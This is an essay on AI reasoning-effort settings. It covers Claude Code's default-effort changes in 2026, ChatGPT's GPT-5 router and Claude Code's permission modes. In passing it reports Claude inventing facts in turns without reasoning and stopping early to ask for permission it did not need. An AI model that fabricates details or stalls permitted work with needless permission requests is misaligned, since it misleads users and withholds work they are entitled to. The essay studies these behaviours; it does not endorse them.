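Anthropic describes an agent at low effort as starting work without an introduction. This gives the user less chance to object, but it doesn't mean the agent would have asked a question at high effort. None of these guides reports how many questions agents ask at each level. Until someone measures this, users have no good reason to expect that changing the effort level will make an agent ask more or less often.

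The GPT-5 guide also suggests giving each tool its own threshold for when the agent should ask the user. A shopping agent should check with the user before paying even if it is only slightly uncertain, but interrupt a search to ask only if it is very uncertain. This is close to Horvitz's rule, and a single effort level for the whole task cannot set different thresholds for different tools.

### Ninety builds of one application

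In *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, Mehta (2026) tested how much a higher reasoning-effort level improves a complete piece of software. In 90 runs, agents received the same detailed specification for a retrospective board, a web application where a team posts and sorts notes about its recent work. The application had to support dragging cards between columns, nested comments and live updates for everyone connected, and it had to run in a Docker container, which packages a program with the software it needs.

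A human evaluator scored each build on 14 criteria, for a maximum of 42 points. A feature earned 3 points if it worked the first time, 2 if the agent fixed it after one corrective prompt, and 1 if it never worked. The corrective prompts described only the symptom. A language model also rated the application's appearance from screenshots, and the evaluator checked its ratings.

The choice of model made the largest difference to the total score. Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each averaged about 41 points, while the two runs with Qwen models, which Mehta ran locally, scored 37 and 24. Only Opus 4.7 offered the xHigh level, so the comparison of effort levels rests on its 48 runs, six in each of eight combinations:

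| Addition to the agent | Perfect first time, High | Perfect first time, xHigh | Median cost, High | Median cost, xHigh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 | $3.06 | $3.33 |
| Browser-testing tool | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | $4.34 | $5.59 |
| Full design prompt | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | $4.28 | $5.17 |
| Short design prompt | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 | $4.14 | $4.73 |

Mehta's main result excludes the short design prompt. In the other three conditions combined, the share of runs that were perfect on the first try rose from 28% (5 of 18) at High to 89% (16 of 18) at xHigh, and corrective prompts fell from 16 to 3. The mean score rose only from 41.0 to 41.8, because an agent that repairs a fault after one prompt still gets two of the three points. The first-try rate is more useful than the mean score for a user who wants to let the agent work unattended.

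Mehta added the short-prompt runs several weeks later as a separate test, so it is reasonable to report them separately. But it is not unusual for a user to ask for an attractive interface, and xHigh produced no more perfect runs in that condition. Across all four conditions, the share of perfect runs still rises substantially, from 25% (6 of 24) to 71% (17 of 24), but the entire gain comes from the other three.

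The browser-testing tool, which let the agent open and inspect the application, raised the median cost by 42% at High and 68% at xHigh without clearly improving the functional score. At High, the mean score was 41.5 with the tool and 41.0 without it, a difference well within the variation between identical runs. At xHigh, both means were 42. Most of the extra cost came from the agent re-reading a conversation that the tool had filled with screenshots and results. The tool also couldn't help with the most common fault, failing the Docker criterion, because the agent can't inspect an application that doesn't start. Across all 90 runs, 44% failed that criterion at first.

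Extra effort was much better value here. With no additions, the median run cost 27 cents more at xHigh than at High, and the average run needed 0.67 fewer corrections. Each avoided correction therefore cost about 40 cents, far less than the developer time needed to notice and describe a fault would cost.

It is less clear why xHigh helped. Without additions, the median run produced about 45,000 output tokens at xHigh and 46,000 at High, which is odd if the higher level makes the model reason more. Mehta's counting method may explain this. The totals run to the end of the session where possible, so at High they include repairing faults. At xHigh, more reasoning at the start may have replaced later repairs.

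Testing one application can show that a higher level is sometimes well worth its price and that a total score can hide this, but it can't show how large the gain would be elsewhere. Many of the failures had the same few causes, such as a database module that would not compile in a small container, so the eighteen runs provide less evidence than eighteen different projects would. Mehta also did not randomise the conditions, relied on a single evaluator for the functional scores, and compared only two neighbouring levels.

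The specification was also detailed, so the agents had little reason to ask what the user wanted. The result therefore supports using a higher effort setting when the request is clear, but it doesn't show that an agent at xHigh would correctly guess an unstated goal.

### Where more effort adds little or does harm

A higher effort level is wasted if the agent would have succeeded at a lower one. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 at all five effort levels on two coding tasks, and the scores did not change. On one of them, a computer-aided design task, the highest level cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest. Both tasks were too easy to reveal an improvement, according to the paper, so this is weak evidence about effort in general. But users also give agents easy tasks, and anyone who keeps the level at max will pay extra for each one.

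Returns diminish on harder tests too. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) compared effort levels in several model families and found that the gains shrank sharply above a moderate level in every one. Very high effort still improved results in competition mathematics but helped little on a broad test of knowledge. Maximum effort lowered accuracy in two cases, for DeepSeek V4 Pro on a set of difficult science questions and for GPT-5.2 on programming problems. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) ran one model, Kimi-K3, at four effort levels on four benchmarks and found that more reasoning did not always raise its success rate.

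*CaveBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about physical systems from images, provides the clearest example of harm from a higher effort setting. When effort rose from Low to High on the same 200 questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemini fell from 15.5% to 8.0%, while that of OpenAI's Sol rose from 59.5% to 74.0%. Gemini was already bad at the task on Low, so this is weak evidence about tasks it does well. The effect on Sol varied by apparatus, with accuracy rising from 40% to 100% on driven pendulums but falling from 70% to 50% on a test of stress patterns in a loaded material. Each apparatus had only ten episodes, so that fall is a difference of two episodes and could easily be chance.

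Averages can also hide losses on particular tasks. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) compared which tasks agents solved at neighbouring effort levels. At the higher level, agents often solved more tasks in total but failed at some they had solved at the lower level. A user who runs a task once can't tell whether it is one of these. Some of the losses may come from ordinary variation rather than the higher setting, since an agent that repeats a task at the same level won't always succeed again. Even then, the user would have paid more for a failed run.

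However, low effort doesn't reliably save money, because an agent that reasons too little can use more tokens on failed attempts. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 55% of episodes at its lowest tested level and all of them at the highest, while its token use hardly changed. Under a harder condition, completion rose from 10% to 90%. In one set of runs, low effort used the most tokens per solved task, at 13,274 compared with 9,741 at medium and 11,652 at high.

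### Predicting how hard a task will be

A higher level is worth choosing when the improvement in the chance of success, multiplied by the loss from a failure, exceeds the extra cost. In Mehta's runs without additions, the chance of a perfect first try rose by 67 percentage points for 27 cents. It did not rise on the design task that Opus 5 could already do, and it fell by 7.5 points for Gemini in *CaveBench*. The user usually knows how much she would lose from a failure, but to choose a level well, she also has to predict the improvement before the agent starts.

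Providers advise developers to choose an effort level by testing. Anthropic recommends trying the levels on the developer's own evaluations, and OpenAI recommends xhigh only when such tests show a clear benefit. Testing is practical for a company that sends thousands of similar requests, but much less so for someone with one intermittent test failure, who would have to solve the problem several times to learn how much effort it needed.

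The model has an advantage here because it can revise its estimate as it works. The developer can't tell from the failure rate whether the cause will take a minute or an hour to fix, but an agent that has read the code and run the tests may be able to. She could watch it and raise the level if it struggles, but that would take the attention the setting was supposed to save. ChatGPT can also choose the model for the user.

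But the agent can't learn from the code how much a proper fix is worth to the developer. An effort level would express this well if it meant "how much a good result is worth to me" and left the model to judge the difficulty. The advice to users mixes value with difficulty. OpenAI recommends high for complex debugging, and Anthropic recommends low for simple tasks, so users who follow it are mostly predicting how hard the task is. Neither company's guidance includes a test of whether users predict this better than the model does.

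## Claude Code's default effort level in early 2026

Users who can't predict how much effort a task needs will often keep the default level, so the provider's choice of default determines how hard the agent works. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default in March 2026 and started raising it again five weeks later. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which Anthropic published on 23 April, explains both decisions and describes how users responded.

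### Why Anthropic chose medium

Claude Opus 4.6 launched in Claude Code in February with high as its default effort level. Some users soon complained that the model occasionally thought for so long that the interface appeared to have frozen. The extra reasoning also used more of their token allowance. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but was much faster and avoided the occasional very long waits.

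Anthropic made medium the default effort level for Max and Team subscribers on 4 March. Its *Changelog* (2026) entry for that day calls medium "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness". By early April, other kinds of account had the same default.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, defended the decision on Hacker News in early April, posting as bcherny. He wrote that medium gave most users the best balance of intelligence, speed and cost. He added that the team has a product principle of avoiding changes to settings on users' behalf, and that ideally medium would have been the default from the start, but the team considered this change important enough to make anyway. It therefore introduced medium with a dialog that let users opt out, and displayed the effort level the first few times they opened the program.

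That principle is hard to apply to a default. A developer who had saved high as her setting would keep it. A colleague who had noticed that high was the default, liked the results and left it alone had made the same choice, but the software had no record of it, so he got medium unless he opted out, just like someone who had never thought about effort. Anthropic could have kept every existing user on high and given medium only to new ones, but then existing users whose sessions seemed to freeze would have had to solve the problem themselves.

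Anthropic was already interrupting users with a dialog, so it could have made them choose, as the firm in Carroll and colleagues' study did with its pension form. A question such as "Would you rather wait longer for better results?" would have recorded a preference that the company could respect the next time it changed the default. Users would also not have had to find the setting themselves, which is part of s in the cost model. Some would have clicked through without reading, but that would have left them no worse off than a default.

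Over the following weeks, Anthropic tried to make the level easier to see and change. From 5 March, it appeared beside the logo and the progress indicator. The company also added notices at startup, a selector inside the interface and, according to the changelog, an /effort command on 14 March. Users could type "ultrathink" to get high effort for one turn without changing the setting. On 10 March, however, Anthropic made the level less visible by replacing a permanent icon with a brief notification. Most users kept the medium setting throughout.

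### Why users wanted high

Soon after the change, users reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. One person who replied to Cherny did not notice the new default until the quality of the output collapsed, spent perhaps a day putting things right, and now sets effort to max. But Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* that Pro subscribers could not change the default in the desktop app or in Cowork, another of Anthropic's agents.

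The users who complained wanted high effort by default and the option to choose less for simple tasks. On 7 April, Anthropic reversed its decision to make medium effort the default, which it has since called "the wrong tradeoff".

The internal tests and the complaints don't necessarily contradict each other. If medium saves two minutes of waiting on every task, but one task goes wrong and wastes an eight-hour day, that failure cancels out the time saved on 240 tasks. Medium could be almost as good as high on most tasks and still be the worse default for people who do difficult work, though it could be the better default for someone who mostly asks for small edits and can see at a glance whether they are right.

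Users also notice too much effort more easily than too little, because they have to sit through the wait. When effort is too low, the agent may introduce a fault that the user discovers days later, and she may blame her own instructions or a hard problem before she thinks of the effort level. People have no reason to change a default if they don't know what they lose by keeping it. This is a good argument for setting the default high and letting impatient users lower it. However, users can't tell from a screen that seems frozen that effort is the cause, so some people would put up with unnecessary waits as well.

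Anthropic also stood to gain from lower effort, which uses less computing power. Nolan described widespread speculation that the company was short of computing power, but Anthropic denied to Axios that a shortage was behind the change (*Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*, 2026). The public facts can't settle the question, because under a flat subscription lower effort both saves the company money and makes the user's allowance last longer.

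The order in which Anthropic restored high effort is equally ambiguous. The report of 23 April gives only 7 April as the date of the reversal, but the changelog shows that the change that day covered only Team and Enterprise customers, developers with their own API key, and people who use Claude through another company's cloud. Pro and Max subscribers, who have individual plans, got high effort on the existing models in a later release, NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117*. Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026) confirms the timing. Many customers in the earlier group pay by the token, so their extra reasoning brings in revenue, whereas a subscriber's extra reasoning only adds to Anthropic's costs. But individual subscribers are also the most likely to run out of allowance at high effort, so Anthropic could have moved them last for their own benefit.

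Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, defaulted to xhigh, a new level between high and max. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* recommends xhigh for most coding work and reserves medium and low for jobs that are tightly defined or where cost or speed matters most. When Opus 4.8 followed in late May, Anthropic (2026) set the default back to high and suggested xhigh for harder tasks. A user who accepted the defaults on Opus models would thus have gone from high to medium, back to high or straight to xhigh, and then to high again within about four months.

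### Other faults in the same weeks

The default was only one of three changes that Anthropic blamed for the complaints.

| Change | In force | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medium effort by default | From 4 March until 7 April, or until the week of 20 April for Pro and Max subscribers | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

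The bug came from an attempt to save money on interrupted sessions. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so later turns include the reasons for earlier edits and tool calls. When a session had been idle for more than an hour, the system had to reprocess the whole conversation anyway, so Anthropic decided to drop the old reasoning once at that point. Instead, the software dropped it on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. Claude worked with less and less record of its reasons, and became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic believes the bug also used up users' allowances faster, because each deletion forced the system to reprocess text it would otherwise have reused.

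The instruction to write less limited final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more, and set a tighter limit on text between tool calls. Several weeks of internal testing showed no harm. In a broader set of tests run later, the instruction lowered scores on one test by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic's usual tests could therefore miss a loss of quality, which is a reason for caution about the earlier finding that medium effort was only slightly less capable. The company has promised broader tests and gradual rollouts for any change that might make the model less capable.

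Neither the bug nor the instruction can explain the earliest complaints. Anthropic was already investigating reports of poor quality in early March, and neither fault existed during the first three weeks of the medium default, from 4 to 25 March. Some of the trouble seems to be older than the new default, though. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, published an analysis of her Claude Code logs. According to Nolan, she found that between late February and early March Claude went from reading several files before changing anything to editing almost immediately. Her analysis put the fall in thinking depth at about 67% by late February, before the default changed on 4 March.

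Cherny replied that Claude Code had stopped displaying the model's reasoning, so the logs probably made the model appear to think less than it did. He also pointed to adaptive thinking, which had arrived with Opus 4.6 on 9 February. Laurenzo linked the shallower thinking to the model stopping early and asking for permission unnecessarily more often. If she is right, an agent that thinks less may interrupt its user more often, which would undermine low effort as a way to avoid questions. But the logs she used may not have contained the reasoning she was trying to measure.

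Other users had trouble at effort levels above the default. Nolan quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, who found Claude Code sloppy even with effort set to max. bcherny checked five sessions sent in by another user and found that every request had run at high effort. Claude had produced no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts, such as the version number of a payment service, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suspected that adaptive thinking was allotting too little reasoning to some turns, and suggested turning it off for the time being. One user who tried this reported a huge improvement, and another saw none.

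Five sessions from one person are too few to establish how common this was, but they illustrate a limit of the setting. A user who chooses high effort still relies on the model's estimate of how hard each step is, and if that estimate is wrong, the chosen level may not help. The faults also made it harder for people to learn what the setting did. Someone who raised the level on 1 April and returned to a session after lunch might have seen Claude get worse and reasonably concluded that more effort was not worth the wait.

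The staggered reversal allows one fairly clean comparison. From 11 to 15 April, Anthropic had fixed the bug but had not yet added the instruction to write less. Team and Enterprise users had high effort by default, while Pro and Max subscribers still had medium. These groups do different work, so comparing their satisfaction directly would show little, but Anthropic could compare how much each group's ratings changed after 7 April. It has not published such figures.

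### How many users "most" might be

Anthropic reports that "most users retained the medium effort default" but gives no percentage. In the cost model, the setting takes less time than asking only if more than 26% of users change it. If 5% of Claude Code users changed their level, the average would be 2.9 minutes per task, compared with 2.5 minutes for asking. If 45% did, it would be 2.1 minutes. Most users would have kept the default in either case, so Anthropic's statement doesn't show whether the setting worked.

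It also doesn't explain why people kept medium. They may have been content with it, as Anthropic's internal tests would predict for anyone with fairly easy tasks. They may not have known about it, like the user who lost a day. Or they may have known and slightly preferred high, but never got round to changing it. The notices and the selector should have done more to inform people than to overcome their inertia. A large jump in switching after each notice appeared would suggest that many people had not known, but Anthropic did not report those figures.

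The March complaints, which came mainly from users who found medium too weak, can't fill this gap. People who post long analyses on GitHub or argue on Hacker News probably give Claude harder work than the average user does, and users who were pleased that small edits had become faster had little reason to write in. The February feedback that led Anthropic to lower the default was also skewed, because it came mainly from people whose sessions had become very slow on high. A random sample of users might have favoured either level, or shown that users were too divided for any single default to suit them.

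Axios also mentions the possibility that people had grown used to Claude and started noticing flaws they had overlooked. This may explain some of the complaints, but Anthropic found three changes that made the product worse.

### How strongly defaults hold elsewhere

Research on other decisions can at least show whether defaults often determine what many people end up with. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets with 73,675 participants in total. Each dataset compared people who would get an option unless they declined it with people who had to request it. The decisions included organ donation, retirement saving and consumer purchases.

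On average, preselecting an option raised the number of people who ended up with it by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no choice, the increase was about 27 percentage points. The effect varied widely and was positive and statistically significant in 46 datasets, not significant in ten, and significantly negative in two. Missing studies don't seem to have inflated the average, since a check suggested that, if anything, the missing studies had larger effects.

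The meta-analysis's 27-point effect means that, in a typical study, the default decided the outcome for roughly a quarter of the participants, who would have ended up with the other option had that been preselected. We can't calculate f, the share of users who change a setting, from this effect, because the same effect can occur with very different values of f. Suppose 63% of people ask for an option when they have to, and 90% have it when it is preselected. Only 10% then decline the preselected option. In another population with the same 27-point effect, 8% might ask for the option and 35% accept it when it is preselected, so 65% decline it.

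Jachimowicz and colleagues also tried to explain why some defaults are stronger than others. Two trained coders rated each study on three possible mechanisms:

- endorsement, where people take the default as a recommendation
- endowment, where they see it as the existing state of affairs and compare other options with it
- ease, where keeping the default takes less effort than changing it.

Defaults had stronger effects where endorsement or endowment played a larger part, but ease made no significant difference. The finding about ease is weak evidence that effort doesn't matter, because the coders had to judge the mechanisms from study descriptions and few studies deliberately varied how hard it was to switch. In retirement saving, making it easier to join a plan did raise participation.

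Endorsement is a plausible reason people kept medium effort in Claude Code. A dialog from the company that built the model told them medium was better for most work, and the company had test results they lacked. Accepting that advice is reasonable and differs from inertia. But a provider's explanation of a new default may also discourage people from considering whether it suits them. Endowment could have favored either level, because existing users were used to the results of high effort but now saw medium as the current level.

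Defaults may also be stronger when people are in a hurry. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) cites the wide variation in the meta-analysis as a reason to doubt that default effects are stable. In four experiments, one on a nationally representative sample, and their own meta-analysis, which added four pilot experiments, White et al. found that preselecting an action had a larger effect when people had little time to decide. When people had more time, preselection had a trivial effect or none. A developer who opens Claude Code to fix a failing test probably wants to dismiss a dialog about effort quickly. She might give the same choice more thought at the end of a long task, when she has just seen how long the agent took and how good the result was.

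An effort level differs from the defaults in these experiments because a developer uses the agent every day and can change the level whenever she likes, whereas people usually answer a question about organ donation once and get no feedback. That should weaken the default's influence over time, but only if she can tell what the level does, which was unusually difficult in March and April.

Anthropic probably has the data for a better answer, because Claude Code had both medium and high effort as defaults within a few months. If few users switched away from either default, then the default decided the level for many of them. If many users switched to high in March but hardly anyone switched to medium after April, then most people with a preference wanted high, and the complainers were more typical than one would guess from their number. Cherny could look up the effort level of individual requests,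 so the company could presumably count them. Employers can now do something similar for their own staff, because the release that restored high effort for Pro and Max subscribers also added the effort level to the usage records that organisations can collect.

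## ChatGPT's model picker and the GPT-5 router

Claude Code's defaults applied one effort level to every task until the user changed it. In August 2025, OpenAI instead gave ChatGPT a router, a program that selects a model for each message. The router made most of the choices between ordinary and reasoning models that users had previously made from a menu called the model picker. OpenAI restored much of the menu within a week, and by September 2026 it had withdrawn automatic switching from its personal plans.

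### The picker before GPT-5

A reasoning model works through a problem before it answers, so it takes longer but does better on hard questions. In spring 2025, ChatGPT's standard model was GPT-4o. Subscribers who wanted more careful work could pick o3 or o4-mini, reasoning models that typically answered in under a minute, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). In May, OpenAI added GPT-4.1 for subscribers, mainly for coding. In June, it gave subscribers on the expensive Pro plan o3-pro, for hard questions that justified a wait of a few minutes.

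The picker in effect let users trade speed for thoroughness, but OpenAI labelled the options with product names. Users had to know that o4-mini reasons before it answers and GPT-4o doesn't. Learning this is part of s, the cost model's term for the effort of finding and changing a setting. Users who left o3 selected after a hard question also had to wait while it reasoned about simple ones, such as how many grams are in an ounce.

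### How the router chose

GPT-5, which OpenAI began rolling out on 7 August 2025, combined a fast model, a reasoning model and a router that chose between them. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) that users no longer needed to choose the "right" model, but subscribers could still select the reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, manually. William Falcon, who runs the AI company Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that the idea of combining several models dates from around 2018.

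OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* lists what the router used to decide:

- the type of conversation
- its complexity
- whether the answer needed tools
- the user's explicit intent, such as "think hard about this" in the message.

OpenAI continued to train the router on records of when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and how often answers were correct. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* points out that OpenAI did not disclose the router's architecture.

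The first three signals describe the task, so only the fourth can express the user's preferred tradeoff, and only if the user thinks to include it. Suppose two people ask whether a lease lets them leave early. One is curious, and the other has to sign within the hour. If they word the question identically, the router can't determine which would be happy to wait a minute for a better answer. Adaptive thinking, which makes a similar judgement inside a single model, has the same problem.

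Training on users' behaviour can teach the router what people usually want. If many users switch to GPT-5 Thinking after asking about leases, the router can learn to use reasoning for such questions. But at launch only paid plans had the picker, so most of these switches presumably came from subscribers, who may be more willing to wait than other users. As the router improves, users switch by hand less often, so OpenAI learns less from their switches.

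### What Altman's figures count

On 10 August, three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the share of people using reasoning models each day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among users on Plus, the $20-a-month plan. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, inferred from the earlier figures that few people had used the old picker to upgrade from GPT-4o.

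For Plus subscribers this is a reasonable reading, because they had paid for access to reasoning models and had to select one to use it. But the share of people who use a feature on a given day is lower than the share who ever use it. If each user of reasoning models used them one day in five, a daily 7% would correspond to 35% of subscribers. The cost model's threshold is 26%, above the first figure and below the second, so the picker could have been a failure or a modest success, depending on how often the same people used it.

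The later figures are harder to interpret. Stokel-Walker wrote in *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* that only one in four paying users was asking for thoroughness, but Altman's post referred only to people "using reasoning models". That would include a Plus subscriber who selected GPT-5 Thinking or typed "think hard", and presumably also one who had a single message routed to the reasoning model without her knowledge.

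Other changes may also have contributed to the rise. "GPT-5 Thinking" is a much clearer label than "o3", so more people may have chosen it deliberately, and many were probably trying out a new product. *OpenAI now gives all GPT-5 users more reasoning power* (Çelebi, 2025) quotes posts in which Altman announced much higher reasoning limits for Plus, but he did so on the same day as the figures, too late to explain much of the rise. According to Stokel-Walker, OpenAI had cut these subscribers' limits drastically at launch, so the 24% may understate demand.

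The rise among free users is better evidence of what the router did, because they had no picker at launch and probably few of them asked the model in their prompts to think hard. If the router accounts for most of the six-point increase, then for every 100 million free users on a given day, about six million more received at least one answer from a reasoning model. They didn't have to find a menu or learn what the models' names meant. Altman's figures don't show how many of those answers were better as a result, or how many of those people would have preferred a faster reply.

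### Manual choices return

Users objected to the launch at once, but much of their anger had little to do with routing. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from the menu, and many people missed it. On 15 August the company made GPT-5's personality warmer, after users found it too reserved and professional. The old picker had let people choose a model for its manner, and even a router that chose well between speed and thoroughness could not satisfy people who had done so.

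Another complaint did concern the router. Users couldn't easily tell which model was answering, as Stokel-Walker noted, so someone who got a poor answer didn't know whether more reasoning might have improved it. In his posts of 10 August, Altman promised an indicator showing which model was answering.

On 12 August, OpenAI gave users a choice of Auto, Fast and Thinking, and advised that "most users will want Auto". It also put GPT-4o back in the picker for all paid users and added a switch that showed more models, including o3 and o4-mini. A Plus subscriber could then have at least eight entries in a menu that OpenAI had set out to simplify five days earlier.

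This arrangement resembled Horvitz's LookOut, which acted on its own estimates unless the user took over. The router chose for people who never opened the menu, and those who knew what they wanted could select it themselves. The setting can therefore be worthwhile even if few people use it, because those who ignore it are no worse off than they would be without it.

On 17 September, after complaints that GPT-5 Thinking was slow, OpenAI added a control for how long the model reasoned. Plus subscribers could choose Standard or Extended, and Pro subscribers could also choose Light or Heavy. ChatGPT kept the selected level until the user changed it. OpenAI also changed the default for Plus from Extended to the quicker Standard. Subscribers who had been happy with the old behaviour had to change a setting to keep it, as Claude Code users did six months later.

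Even a saved setting didn't guarantee the same amount of thinking. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time for Standard and Light because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It also shortened Extended by mistake, so people who had chosen that setting got less thinking than before until OpenAI restored it on 4 February.

The router could also override the user's choice of model for safety reasons. OpenAI used it to send conversations that showed signs of acute distress to reasoning models. In October 2025, after judging that GPT-5 Instant, the fast model, handled these conversations equally well, OpenAI began sending them there instead, even when the user had selected a different non-reasoning model.

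### OpenAI withdraws automatic switching

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped switching models automatically for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. These users got the fast GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking from a tools menu. OpenAI wrote in its release notes that the change was "to maximize choice". This is a strange description, because free users could already select Thinking. They lost the option of letting ChatGPT decide, although they could now be sure of a fast reply unless they selected Thinking.

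Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributed the decision to cost-cutting. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* put more emphasis on users' impatience. It argued that people have learned to expect faster products to be better, that this is often wrong for AI, and that OpenAI should educate users instead of removing the router. But for many everyday questions the fast answer is just as good, so users don't need to unlearn their preference for speed in those cases.

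Paying users kept automatic switching for longer, but OpenAI gradually made it less prominent. In March 2026 it moved Auto from the main menu to a "Configure" panel, where it became an option to switch automatically from Instant to Thinking. In June it renamed the reasoning levels to Medium, High and Extra High, so the menu described effort instead of products. In August it added a slider for Plus and Pro users and a Think button for free and Go users. On 14 September, without giving a reason, it ended automatic switching for Plus and Pro users, except for safety purposes.

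The arrangement in autumn 2026 is set out in OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*:

| Plan | Automatic switching to more reasoning | What users can choose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free and Go | Ended December 2025 | Think button |
| Plus | Ended September 2026 | Instant, Medium, High |
| Pro | Ended September 2026 | Instant, Medium, High, Extra High, Pro |
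| Business | Available, with a setting to control it | Instant, Medium, High, Extra High, Pro |

The menu partly resembles the old picker, but its options describe how much thought an answer gets, and the model still adjusts its reasoning to the question within each level. OpenAI had said from the start that it planned to combine the fast and reasoning models into one, so ending the router doesn't necessarily mean it considered the router a mistake. Since June, phone users on paid plans have also been able to choose a model for a single message by holding down the send button, so they don't have to keep using a level for questions it doesn't suit.

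It is unclear how many people now use these controls. The release notes contain no newer figures than Altman's percentages. GPT-5.5 Instant was the most-used model in ChatGPT, according to an entry from June 2026, but it was also the default, so its popularity doesn't show how many people considered the alternatives. A count of Plus subscribers who used reasoning just before and just after 14 September would help to separate cases where the router chose reasoning from cases where the user did.

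TheWinCentral, a small technology site, reports that less than 1% of paid subscribers used Light, the lowest thinking level, before OpenAI removed it in June. This figure may understate Light's use among those who could select it, because OpenAI initially offered it only to Pro subscribers. If that was still true, and Pro accounted for 5% of paid subscribers, 1% of all paid subscribers would be a fifth of those with access.

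### Whose cost an automatic choice serves

More reasoning takes more of the user's time and more of the provider's computing power, so their interests can diverge. As with a higher effort level, reasoning is worthwhile for the user when dL > w, where d is the reduction in the chance of a wrong answer, L is the loss from a wrong answer, and w is the loss from the extra wait. If reasoning makes an error 12 percentage points less likely, an error wastes ten minutes, and the extra wait takes one minute, the user saves an average of 1.2 minutes by waiting one minute and should want the reasoning.

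The provider also pays k for computing. A router that takes this into account would use reasoning only when dL > w + k. If k equals half a minute of the user's time, w + k is 1.5 minutes and the router selects the fast model, although a subscriber who pays a flat fee would have chosen reasoning.

OpenAI's published list of the router's signals doesn't include computing costs, so outsiders can't tell whether the router weighed them. Costs did affect the choice of model in other ways. When users reached their usage limits, ChatGPT switched them to smaller models. In August 2025, OpenAI restricted GPT-4.5 to Pro subscribers because of a shortage of processors, and Altman wrote that the company would have to make "capacity tradeoffs", including between existing users and new ones.

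The router may have raised OpenAI's costs as well as lowered them. If it caused most of the rise among free users, it gave expensive answers to millions of people who paid nothing. It could still have saved money on subscribers who would otherwise have left o3 selected for every trivial question. The net effect depends on how many messages it moved in each direction, which can't be worked out from Altman's figures because they count people rather than messages.

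A manual control can suit the provider's budget even better. If under 1% of free users choose reasoning on a given day and the default is the cheapest model, giving them the choice costs the company very little. OpenAI ended automatic switching for free users and its cheapest plan in December 2025, and for Plus and Pro only nine months later, which fits this explanation. Another possible explanation is that free users may ask easier questions and be less willing to wait. OpenAI's observation that users prefer faster responses gives some support to the second explanation, but, as with Claude Code, users notice delays more easily than mistakes.

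The best arrangement for users seems to be the one OpenAI offered in August 2025, which combined automatic selection with a manual choice that overrides it. It would work better still if ChatGPT always showed which model had answered and if each level kept the same meaning. Business customers still have a similar arrangement, but when ChatGPT automatically adds reasoning to a message, OpenAI may deduct it from the user's reasoning allowance, even though the menu still shows Instant.

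## How Claude Code users set approval modes

By mid-2026, most Claude Code users had loosened their approval settings at least once to let the agent do more without their consent. In contrast, most kept the default effort level, and few people seem to have used ChatGPT's old picker to get a reasoning model.

### The modes before August 2026

Until August 2026, new users of Claude Code started in Manual mode. The agent could read files in the project freely, but had to ask before most edits, network connections and shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system, such as one that runs a test suite or deletes a folder). Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes the alternatives:

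| Mode | What Claude can do without a permission prompt | Intended use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manual | Read files and run commands that only read | Checking each action as it comes up |
| Accept edits | Also edit, move and delete files in the project folder | Reviewing the changes afterwards |
| Plan | Explore and write a plan, but not edit the code | Agreeing on an approach first |
| Don't ask | Only what the user has approved in advance; Claude Code refuses the rest | Automated jobs with nobody watching |
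| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | Containers and other isolated machines |

In a terminal, users can cycle through the first three modes with one key combination, so the effort of changing the setting (s in the cost model) is close to zero. Bypass mode appears in that cycle only if the user has enabled it, for example by starting the program with the option "dangerously-skip-permissions". Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced a mode with automatic review as an optional preview.

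A mode applies to the whole session, while an allow rule covers one type of action. According to Anthropic, if Claude asks to run "npm test", which starts a project's tests, and the user picks "Yes, and don't ask again", the resulting rule allows commands that begin with "npm test" in all future sessions in that repository. Approval for file edits lasts only until the session ends. Users can also write rules by hand, including deny rules, which override allow rules.

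The developer with the intermittent test failure could avoid thirty prompts with one allow rule, because the agent has to run the same tests repeatedly to catch the fault. The agent would still have to ask before publishing the fix.

Other rules permit far more than they seem to. A rule that allows any command starting with "python" lets the agent run any Python program, including one that deletes or uploads files. A user who adds this rule only to stop Claude from asking about small scripts gives up most of the protection of Manual mode.

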